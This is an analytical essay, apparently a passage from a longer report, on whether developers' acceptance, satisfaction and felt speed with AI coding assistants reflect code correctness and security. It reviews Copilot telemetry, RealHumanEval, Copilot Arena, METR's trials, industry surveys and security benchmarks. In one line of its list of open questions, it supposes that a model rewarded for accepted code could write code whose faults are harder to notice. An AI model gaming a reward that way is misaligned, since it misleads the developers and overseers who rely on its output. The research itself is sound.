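It is unclear how AI-written faults divide among these stages. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that studies most often report functional and stability bugs, but researchers may find these more easily than vulnerabilities or poor design. The stage at which a fault appears also depends on the team. For example, a race condition can appear in tests if the team simulates heavy traffic. If the conditional view is right, acceptance and retention should follow correctness more closely in teams that test more.

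A company might also be able to infer hidden faults from visible ones. In *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, Krycho replies to Willison that a tool that gets basic, easily checked things wrong will certainly get subtler things wrong too. Krycho calls this common sense and offers no data. If it holds when comparing models, the model whose code developers delete least often may also write the fewest vulnerabilities, even if developers never notice any. The connection could fail if vendors filter out the visible faults and leave the hidden ones.

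### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to several questions that evidence could answer:

- Do developers accept correct suggestions more often than incorrect ones, and does the difference shrink when code is longer or more fluent? The convenience view predicts that it does. The argument from use can tolerate a small difference at first if developers discard bad code later.
- Do developers who feel faster and more satisfied also finish correct work sooner? If satisfaction mainly reflects saved effort, the two could easily come apart.
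- Given two suggestions that work equally well, do developers reject the insecure one more often? The conditional view predicts little difference unless something draws their attention to security.
- Months later, does code that developers kept or merged turn out to have fewer faults than comparable code they turned down? The argument from use needs this to be true, while the conditional view expects it mainly for faults that appear early.
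- How many of the faults that developers miss when reading do they find by running the code, and which kinds remain?
- Do models that make fewer visible mistakes also make fewer hidden ones? If so, acceptance could help to rank models even for faults that users never see.
- When a company rewards a model for accepted code, does the model write more correct code, or code whose faults are harder to notice?

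## Do developers accept correct suggestions more often than incorrect ones?

Few studies record both whether a developer accepted a suggestion and whether it was correct. The assertion experiment by Kaufman and colleagues comes close, but its programmers were judging correctness, whereas a developer who accepts a suggestion may only think the code is a useful start. Most other researchers compare acceptance with data that is easier to collect, such as how productive developers feel or how models score on benchmarks.

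### GitHub's survey of Copilot users

GitHub's telemetry study, *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, is still cited in support of the acceptance rate, although Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues did not measure correctness. In early 2022, they emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 responses to about four weeks of usage data. Respondents rated 12 statements on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a productivity score. Most of the statements concerned speed, effort and satisfaction. Only one concerned code quality, namely that the code was better than what the respondent would have written without Copilot.

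For the average respondent, Copilot found 13,085 points at which a completion might be appropriate and showed 1,872 completions. The numbers then fell as follows:

| Stage | Completions per respondent | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 504 | 100% |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 | 65% |
| Unchanged after 2 minutes | 289 | 57% |
| Unchanged after 5 minutes | 262 | 52% |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 | 48% |
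| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 | 76% |

Respondents accepted about 27% of the completions they saw. They changed or deleted more than half of those within ten minutes, though many of the changes were small.

Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with the productivity score of any usage measure, at 0.24, which means it accounts for about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt. The share of accepted completions still unchanged after ten minutes had a correlation of zero with the score. Including completions with small edits raised the correlation only to 0.04, which is not statistically significant.

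Developers who kept more of what they accepted did not feel more productive. This surprised Ziegler and colleagues, who suggest that a template to tinker with can help as much as a correct but obvious line. That explanation fits the convenience view well. The finding doesn't show that retention is unrelated to correctness, because a developer who promptly fixes every bug will have low retention and good code. The correlations also compare developers with one another, so they can't show whether individual developers accepted better suggestions than they rejected.

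Later work sometimes overstates the result. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) cites it as showing that acceptance "strongly correlates" with perceived productivity, but the correlation was only 0.24. Ziegler and colleagues were more careful, noting that a developer who accidentally accepted 80% of suggestions because of a faulty Tab key would probably not be more productive, and that feeling productive is not the same as finishing a task sooner.

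The researchers also found that acceptance varied with the time of the week. Users in the United States accepted 21.2% of completions during working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends. When the researchers modelled these differences, the day itself mattered very little. People who did most of their coding on weekdays accepted fewer completions in general, and everyone tended to accept more at the times when they usually coded. For example, weekday programmers accepted fewer completions than usual when they worked on a Saturday. The researchers don't explain why habit has this effect. A company that compares two models using different groups of users could mistake a difference of two percentage points caused by the users' habits for evidence that one model is better.

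### Ratings compared with test results

Dibia and colleagues compared programmers' ratings of code suggestions with test results. If a rating of at least "somewhat useful" counts as acceptance, programmers accepted 97% of the suggestions that passed the tests and 42% of those that failed. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished correct suggestions from incorrect ones, was about 2.1, compared with 0.6 in the assertion experiment.

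However, the participants saw the unit tests and a correct solution next to the AI's code. Before rating the AI code's usefulness, they had to say whether the two pieces of code did the same thing, without knowing which was the AI's, and the five who did this best won an extra $50. Their ratings therefore show roughly what programmers would accept if they already knew the answer, which they don't at work.

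Even with this help, perceived accuracy had a correlation of only 0.66 with the test results. Part of the gap is probably due to the scale, since a person can rate code as nearly right but tests only pass or fail. The failing solutions also varied a lot in usefulness. Those that looked little like the correct solution mostly got low ratings, while those that resembled it got ratings from low to high.

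Comparing the two experiments suggests that programmers prefer correct code but often can't identify it without a reference to check it against. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different code and asked different questions. If this conclusion holds, giving developers such a reference will help more than telling them to be more careful.

### Completions in real use

In *Language Models for Code Completion*, Izadi, Katzy and colleagues (2024) studied developers doing their own work with Code4Me, a free editor extension the researchers released. It offered single-line completions from three public models, and 1,203 people used it between June 2022 and July 2023. For each completion, the extension recorded what the models proposed, what the user selected and how the line read 30 seconds later, which the researchers treated as the correct answer.

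Users accepted 4.91% of completions on average, and the accepted ones were much closer to the final version of the line. On ROUGE-L, which measures how much two texts overlap in the same order, accepted completions mostly scored between 50 and 80 out of 100, compared with 20 to 40 for all completions.

This evidence that developers pick the right suggestions is partly circular. Accepting a completion puts it into the file, so the line will resemble it half a minute later unless the developer has changed it. A developer who accepts a bug without noticing it would produce a perfect score. The final line is also just what the developer wrote, and nobody tested whether it worked.

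The rejected completions are more informative because they did not influence the final line in this way. The researchers spent about 540 hours examining 1,690 requests by hand and found 605 predictions that matched the final line exactly but that the user had not accepted. In these cases the developer apparently wanted the suggested code but got it some other way. Some may have typed it before they noticed the suggestion, or taken the same line from a competing tool. Rejection is therefore weak evidence that a completion was wrong, and H can be low for reasons unrelated to how developers judge code.

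Acceptance also seemed to depend on how much typing a completion saved. Java and Python completions were about equally close to the final lines, but users accepted Java completions more often. Izadi and colleagues suggest that Java takes longer to type, so Java programmers gain more from waiting for the tool.

### Acceptance and performance in RealHumanEval

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether developers' acceptance of suggestions can show which model is better. Its 243 participants worked in an online code editor, each with one of seven models or, in a control group of 39, no AI. Three of the models offered completions and four answered questions in a chat window. Participants had 35 minutes to complete as many short Python tasks as they could, including interview-style problems, data manipulation and changes to existing code. They could run their code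 and check it against test cases, but a task counted as complete only if the submitted code passed a separate set of private tests.

Participants without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table combines the completion and chat versions of each model for time and helpfulness:

| Model | Completions accepted | Chat answers copied | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Time per task compared with no AI |
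|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 29% | 4.2 | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 27% | 3.3 | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | 5.1 | 78 seconds shorter |

People who used GPT-4o through chat gave it the highest helpfulness rating, 6.9, but it saved them only 60 seconds per task. The researchers added GPT-4o later and did not randomly assign people to it. No model increased the number of tasks completed by a statistically significant amount.

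Benchmark scores predicted users' speed somewhat better than acceptance did, but speed did not rise in proportion to scores. On HumanEval, a benchmark of small Python problems, the chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than that of CodeLlama-7b, and its users finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, and the margin of error for that difference includes zero.

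Acceptance and copying matched the helpfulness ratings exactly. CodeLlama-34b ranked last on all three measures, although it saved about a minute per task and CodeLlama-7b saved no time. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because with only three models, one uncertain reversal is enough to make two rankings look unrelated. GPT-3.5 comes first in every column of the table, so the rankings by acceptance and speed differ only in the order of the two CodeLlama models. The difference between those two models' acceptance rates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), as could the time CodeLlama-34b saved compared with no AI (p = 0.12).

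Participants' complaints suggest another explanation. Of those who used CodeLlama-34b for completions, 54% mentioned that it lacked context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some of its suggestions were unrelated to the preceding code or in the wrong programming language, so participants were right to reject them. They may have rejected many obviously bad suggestions and saved a lot of time with the few they accepted. In that case, they could tell good suggestions from bad ones, but ranking the models by acceptance rate still gave the wrong order because the rate doesn't measure how much time each accepted suggestion saves. Speed may also have mattered, since the chat version of CodeLlama-34b took about 10 seconds to answer, twice as long as the other two.

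Retention matched the time savings better than acceptance did. The researchers checked whether each accepted completion was still in the code, exactly as suggested, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Completions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, in line with the time savings. In GitHub's data, retention was almost unrelated to how productive people felt. Both results could be right if acceptance mostly reflects how helpful a tool feels and retention reflects how much it helps. But the evidence that retention reflects how much a tool helps comes from only three models, with completions tracked for one minute.

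Like GitHub's trial of code quality, RealHumanEval tested finished programs, so it can't provide values for H and F.

### Choosing between two models

Acceptance rates are hard to compare between models partly because each model's users have different habits and projects. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by showing each developer two models' completions for the same code at once, in random order. Developers pressed Tab to accept the upper completion or Shift+Tab to accept the lower one, and each acceptance counted as a vote. Over three months, 1,642 users of this editor extension cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The median vote came 7 seconds after the completions appeared, so most users probably read them.

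Chi and colleagues ranked the models by their chance of winning such a contest and compared this ranking with three coding benchmarks, which score models by running their code against tests. The rank correlations were between −0.15 and 0.10, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation was higher, at 0.62, with the ranking for coding questions on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on two anonymous chatbot answers.

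If benchmarks measure correctness, these votes appear not to follow it at all, though with only ten models, even a correlation of 0.62 is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The benchmarks may also represent users' work poorly. Chi and colleagues point out that algorithm puzzles, which are common in benchmarks, made up only 18% of their users' tasks. Users also worked in 103 programming languages and often in much longer files. Votes on website and server code differed substantially from votes on algorithms for 28 of 90 pairings of models. Smaller models tended to do better on benchmarks than with users, possibly because their training had included too many benchmark-style problems.

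A model could therefore write correct code for a contest but incorrect code for a real website, and developers would be right to vote against it. Checking this would require tests for the code users were writing. Chi and colleagues also see it as an advantage of votes that developers can favor code that is slightly wrong but still useful, so they were not trying to measure correctness alone.

Users were also less likely to accept either completion when the slower model took longer. The extension waited for both completions before showing them, so neither model gained an advantage from speed. An ordinary acceptance rate doesn't control for delay, so a company can raise it by making the same model faster.

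A newer study, *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), finds that correctness does influence preferences. It compared 31 models using more than 800,000 votes on coding questions from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). It measured how often each model's code passed tests and how often it followed an added instruction about style or structure, such as a limit on line length or on the number of branches in a function. A weighted combination of the two scores matched the votes better than either alone. On practical programming tasks, the best combination gave instruction following a weight of 40% or 70%, depending on the type of correlation used.

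For those practical tasks, instruction following alone predicted the models' ranking better than correctness alone. For contest problems, correctness was clearly the better predictor. A contest solution mainly needs to be correct, while someone building a website also cares how the code is written.

The mixture's advantage is partly built in, because the researchers chose the weights that best fit the votes, and a mixture chosen this way can never fit them worse than its better ingredient. The leading models were also very close on correctness, with seven passing between 46% and 52% of the practical tasks. Voters therefore had few differences in correctness to notice, and style could easily determine the order. This may happen more often as models improve, which would make votes a weaker indicator of correctness even if voters were as good at recognizing it as before.

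Style and correctness can also conflict. When Zhong and colleagues gave models five such instructions one after another on the practical tasks, the pass rate fell by an average of 9.3% relative to the original. A user who asks for tidier code and then votes for it may be choosing code that works slightly less often.

All these votes depend on what people can see. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, argue that people often misjudge code they have only read, so their website runs both models' programs and lets users try them before voting. For example, two models asked for a photo gallery may write equally plausible code even though only one program produces a working page. The researchers collected 4,731 votes this way and found that most language models were better at predicting which program people had preferred when shown the results of running the code. This suggests that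 voters were responding at least partly to what the programs did. However, a user who likes how the gallery page works on the screen may never test it with a missing image.

People also disagree about which code is better. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), 18 developers compared pairs of AI-written solutions to problems from two benchmarks with a combined 309 tasks. Three people judged each pair, and 145 pairs had no conflicting preferences. Whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on who judges it, so if correctness had decided most of these choices, there should have been less conflict, unless both solutions were right or both were wrong.

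There is even less evidence about agents. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compares the satisfaction of 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with benchmark results. The two differed substantially, and ranked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 in opposite orders. As with Copilot Arena, the benchmarks may not have measured what users needed, or users may not have noticed problems in the code.

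### From older models to those of late 2026

Most of these figures come from models that are now several generations old and whose mistakes were easier to see. When Izadi and colleagues sorted the errors in their three models' completions, about 70% of the labels for errors by the model itself were for a wrong variable, function, value or type, and only 6% were for code whose overall meaning was wrong. A developer who already knows which variable comes next can quickly reject a line that uses the wrong one. Other completions repeated themselves until they ran out of space.

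Current models rarely make mistakes like these, and the mistakes they still make are harder to spot, so F may be higher now than in the older studies. But developers have had years to learn where assistants go wrong, and many of the mistakes that would once have misled them no longer occur. Neither effect has been reliably measured on the models of late 2026.

The participants are a smaller problem than the models. In RealHumanEval, 80% were students, though only 35% of all participants had less than two years of professional experience. Professionals know their own codebase and might spot a wrong assumption that a student would miss. But the students had short, self-contained tasks and tests they could run at any time, which is more help than many professionals get. Dibia and colleagues recruited professional programmers from a large technology company, who also valued a lot of failing code.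 Students may accept more or fewer suggestions than professionals overall, but this would distort a comparison between models only if it affected some models more than others.

The biggest change has been in how often the code is correct. Suppose developers still accept 74% of correct suggestions and 51% of incorrect ones, as in the assertion experiment. If 60% of a model's suggestions are correct, then 69% of the accepted ones are. If 95% are correct, then 96.5% of the accepted ones are. Accepted code is much more reliable in the second case, but almost entirely because the model is better. Developers' choices raise the share of correct code by only 1.5 percentage points in the second case, compared with about 9 in the first.

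The same figures show why acceptance may become a poor way to compare strong models. If a new model raises the share of correct suggestions from 95% to 97%, it makes 40% fewer mistakes, but the acceptance rate rises only from 72.9% to 73.3%. With millions of suggestions, a vendor can easily detect a change of half a point. But in GitHub's data, the difference in acceptance between working hours and weekends was about five times as large, and a slightly faster response or a tidier style could raise acceptance by the same half point without reducing mistakes.

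## Do satisfaction and felt speed match measured results?

Companies often report acceptance rates alongside findings that developers like the assistant and say it makes them faster. In GitHub's survey, acceptance rate was the usage measure that best predicted how productive developers felt, though the relationship was weak. This supports acceptance rate as a measure of how much an assistant helps only if developers can judge that accurately.

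### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do, compared felt speed with measured speed in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards for contributions. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Because the tasks were already fixed, longer code or work split into smaller pieces could not by itself make AI look more productive.

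The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. On the 136 tasks where AI was available, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. The table scales the results to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
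| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The confidence interval for the measured time runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. Even the lower end is well above the 80 minutes developers believed they took. Random assignment makes the slowdown a causal result for these developers and tasks.

The felt and measured figures both come from the developers. The measured one combines the times they reported for individual tasks, while the felt one is their overall impression at the end. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is hard to observe because nobody does the same task both with and without AI.

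Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that AI made the work less effortful. This may have made the work feel faster, but Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this explanation unclear.

The developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated. Most reported making major changes to clean up its code, and the developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning its output. A rate near 44% would still compare well with the 33% that Zoominfo reported for completions. A manager who saw only acceptance and satisfaction figures could easily have concluded that AI was saving time.

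There was little sign that AI had made the finished code worse. Pull requests looked similar in quality with and without it, and developers took about as long either way to make the changes reviewers requested. These developers seem to have judged code carefully but misjudged how long their work took.

The slowdown may not apply to other kinds of work. AI slowed developers down more on tasks they knew well, and Becker and colleagues say that it could greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reviews several earlier trials that found speedups. In GitHub's trial with 95 freelancers, those with Copilot built a small web server 55.8% faster. In a trial at ANZ Bank with about 100 participants, those with Copilot finished short Python problems 42.3% faster and wrote code with fewer bugs. A Google trial with 96 developers found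 a 21% speedup, but it was not statistically significant after adjusting for proficiency and familiarity with the task. People who say AI makes them faster may therefore be right about small new programs, even if they are wrong about large old ones.

### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated in February that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The slowdown had apparently turned into a speedup, although both intervals include zero.

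METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part.

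Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often did other work while an agent was running. Some developers told METR that the quality of their work, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between the two conditions, so their times were not for equivalent work.

METR is considering other designs, such as shorter and more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, or assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. All of these have drawbacks. For example, the last would avoid withheld tasks, but would probably drive away even more of the developers who depend on AI.

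The second trial also offers some evidence that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers may be better at ranking tasks by how much AI will help than at estimating the size of the benefit.

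### Felt speed in 2026

Self-reported gains are much larger than any these trials measured. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speedup of 3x, meaning work takes a third of the time. The most favorable end of the interval for returning developers in the second trial was 38% less time, a speedup of about 1.6x. Part of the difference may be real, since the survey covers newer tools and presumably includes the kind of enthusiast who avoided the trial.

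However, METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey. METR suspects the staff had its earlier findings in mind. If so, what people have read about AI affects how much they believe it helps them.

Self-reported gains also rose in one survey and fell in another. METR's respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. In surveys by Atlassian, which sells tools for software teams, the share of developers who reported saving at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Models improved over that period, so they are unlikely to have become so much less useful. Developers may have changed what they compare themselves with as their memory of working without AI faded, or the two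 years' samples may have differed.

Atlassian also found that engineering leaders spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. A developer who finishes sooner but passes problems on to others will truthfully report saving time, even if the team as a whole has saved none. Two other vendors describe similar bottlenecks. *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*, from Sonar, which sells code-checking software, reports that faster code generation has not brought the large productivity gains many expected. The survey drew more than 1,100 responses. JetBrains found that teams were reporting pressure on reviews and concerns about reliability, according to *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026).

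### Falling trust and rising use

In surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to the site's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). But the share who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, as The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports.

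In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025*, 3% of respondents highly trusted the accuracy of AI tools' output in their development workflow and 30% somewhat trusted it, while 26% somewhat distrusted it and 20% highly distrusted it. About 60% viewed using AI tools in their workflow favorably, down from over 70% in the two previous years.

More than 33,000 people answered the trust question, but only about 26,400 had said they currently used AI tools. Unless thousands skipped the usage question, around a fifth of the answers about trust came from people who did not use the tools, so trust among users may have been higher than 33%.

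Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) changed the question to "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" in your workflow? The 14,304 people who answered could choose from a new list:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16% |
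| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |

Stack Overflow's reported increase in trust from 31% to 87% is not a valid comparison, because the 87% counts every answer that includes some trust. That includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks, many of whom might have chosen "somewhat distrust" a year earlier. The 31% also differs slightly from the 33% in the 2025 results. The question about attitudes changed less, and 62% were favorable in 2026, so the earlier decline has at least stopped. Among daily users the share was 71%, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), but people who like a tool are more likely to use it every day. Our World in Data cautions that the samples are not random, because frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

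None of this shows whether developers trust AI about as much as its accuracy warrants, because that would require data on how often the AI was right. Trust fell between 2024 and 2025 even though models were getting better. Developers may have trusted the older models too much, or they may have begun giving AI harder work.

Developers can reasonably use a tool they doubt. If a third of suggestions are wrong but each takes only a few seconds to check, a developer may save time while trusting none of them. The most popular answer in 2026 describes this policy, but giving that answer doesn't show that a developer follows it. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) quotes an industry report in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code, yet less than half consistently verified it. The 96% is not very informative, since almost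 nobody should fully trust any code, but the low rate of checking is hard to reconcile with good calibration. It also fits the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which half the respondents sometimes approved code they did not fully understand. The developers in METR's first trial rejected or repaired much of the code they got, though they worked on projects with demanding reviewers and mostly recorded their screens, which may have made them more careful.

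Developers distinguish between speed and quality when surveyed about both. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 69% of AI agent users agreed that agents had increased their productivity, but only 38% agreed that agents had improved their code quality, and 30% disagreed. Two thirds of all respondents had encountered AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". A company that asks only about productivity or satisfaction will miss doubts about quality.

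The same split appears in *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a report from DORA, Google's research program on how teams build and release software. More than 80% of respondents believed AI had increased their productivity, while 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated.

### Output and quality in whole projects

Measured output has risen sharply at some AI companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, though some colleagues dispute this. Epoch AI, a research group, examined merged pull requests in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of the days they worked, contributors merged changes that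 three AI models estimated would take an experienced developer over 24 hours without AI.

These results suggest that large felt speedups are at least partly real. But Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good now as it was before 2025, and Epoch AI counts merged work without checking it for defects.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured both output and quality in 806 open-source projects that had added configuration files for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It compared changes in these projects with changes in 1,380 matched projects that had not added the files. For example, if warnings rose by 50% in the Cursor projects and by 15% in the others over the same months, the estimated effect of Cursor would be an increase of about 30%.

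In a study by He and colleagues, projects added three to five times as many lines in their first month with Cursor as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months. Averaged over the whole period, lines added rose by 29%, while commits barely changed. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and these increases lasted. Projects with more warnings and complexity later added code more slowly. Developers who remember the first few weeks could therefore sincerely report that Cursor made them several times faster, long after the effect had worn off.

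The warnings cover possible problems with reliability, security and maintenance, not confirmed defects. In a second model that adjusted for how much code each project was adding, Cursor still increased complexity, but warnings rose in line with the size of the codebase. Even if the number of problems per line stays the same, a team with more code has more problems to deal with.

Comparing projects that adopted Cursor with projects that didn't gives stronger evidence than a simple correlation, but weaker evidence than a randomized trial. The comparison depends on the assumption that the two groups would have developed similarly without Cursor. That assumption could be wrong if teams adopted Cursor just as they began a burst of new work, which would add code and complexity with any tool. Some projects in the comparison group probably used other AI assistants, so the results describe the effect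 of adopting Cursor rather than the effect of using AI at all.

Borg and colleagues found no such harm in a controlled experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Participants first added a feature to a Java web application with or without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned other developers to extend one of the resulting versions without AI or the original author's help. If AI had made the code harder to work with, developers extending the AI-assisted versions should have taken longer or produced worse code than those extending the others.

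The researchers found no significant difference in either time or quality. They had registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose the most striking comparison afterwards. The lead author works for CodeScene, whose quality score the experiment used. CodeScene makes money by finding problems in code, so a null result doesn't obviously promote its product. The result doesn't rule out a small difference, and the experiment took place in late 2024, before agents were common.

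Developers who used AI had a 30.7% lower median completion time in the first phase than those who did not. Borg and colleagues treat this result as observational, unlike the randomized comparison in the second phase, so other differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap.

The two studies can both be right. Borg and colleagues tested single features written with AI, which may be as easy to extend as any others. He and colleagues observed something closer to months of such features accumulating, which may make a project grow faster than its developers can clean it up.

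DORA looks at stability, which concerns how often new releases cause failures that a team has to fix. In 2024, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% decrease in the amount of software teams delivered and a 7.2% decrease in stability, according to *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026) by Encore, a software vendor. By 2025, AI was improving delivery instead, "but often at the cost of stability", Harvey (2025) writes in *DORA 2025*. Harvey, quoted by TechTarget, was not surprised, because teams under pressure tend to become faster first and more stable later.

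DORA's findings are correlations from surveys, so they can't separate the effect of AI from that of, for example, rushed managers who also push AI tools. A newer DORA report, from May 2026, describes productivity falling for one to three months after adoption before output climbs, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). In the Cursor projects, by contrast, output jumped at first, but the gain faded within two months. A company that surveys its developers a few weeks after buying an assistant could therefore get misleadingly good or bad results.

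## Do developers notice insecure suggestions?

Overlooking a vulnerability leaves code insecure, while misjudging how long the work takes need not affect the code's quality. How much these oversights matter depends first on how often assistants suggest insecure code.

### How often models write insecure code

The best-known early figure for insecure suggestions comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2022), in which Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios designed around dangerous types of weakness. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable, according to Andročec (2026) in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*. A 2023 replication found that the vulnerable share had fallen from about 37% to 27%, according to Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*.

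Pearce and colleagues deliberately chose scenarios where security mistakes are likely. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) note in *Lost at C* that Siddiq and colleagues found certain weaknesses in only around 2% of Copilot's answers to the small general problems in the HumanEval benchmark. The rate in ordinary work depends on how often a developer's tasks involve risks such as passwords, databases or text typed by strangers.

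More recent figures come from Veracode, which sells security testing and tools for fixing vulnerabilities. Its benchmark has 80 coding tasks that can each be completed securely or insecurely, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). The prompts don't mention security. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported in July that models passed 56% of the security tests on average, about the same as a year earlier, although nearly all their code compiled. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68%.

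In October, Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. It called this the first meaningful gain since 2025 and gave the previous high as 68%. But Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in November 2025, so the best score rose by only one point in about a year.

The improvement was also uneven across flaws, as Vonk (2026) reports in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*. Between July and October, the pass rate stayed at about 87% for weak cryptography, rose from 83% to 83.7% for SQL injection (the flaw in the login page described earlier), and rose from 15% to 18% for cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. Most of the gain in the average must therefore have come from the fourth flaw, log injection, in which an attacker plants false entries in a program's records.

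Veracode benefits commercially from alarming results, and it tests models without the tools an agent might use to check its work. Its tasks are also meant to elicit errors, so the October results don't mean that 38% of everyday AI code is insecure. The differences in failure rates between types of flaw are more informative. A developer who has learned that an assistant usually writes safe database queries could easily expect its web pages to be safe too, but the models failed 82% of the cross-site scripting tests.

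### Two experiments with and without an assistant

Unlike these tests, two experiments from 2022 involved developers who could reject the code. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code, while Sandoval and colleagues found little or no harm.

| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
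|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 with the assistant, 14 without; 85% students | 29 with the assistant, 29 without; nearly all students |
| Tasks | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Eleven functions for a shopping list in C |
| Time allowed | Two hours | Two weeks |
| OpenAI model | codex-davinci-002 | code-cushman-001 |
| Form of help | Answers to prompts, which participants could copy | Short completions in the editor |
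| Security score | Share of answers rated secure | Security bugs per line of code |

Perry and colleagues told participants that the problems were security-related. Everyone could search the internet. Two researchers rated each answer for correctness and security, and discussed disagreements with a third. The shares of fully secure answers were:

| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
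| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

The assistant group did worse on the first four tasks. On the C task, the researchers found no large difference in security, and some participants solved an easier version of the problem, which gave them fewer chances to make mistakes.

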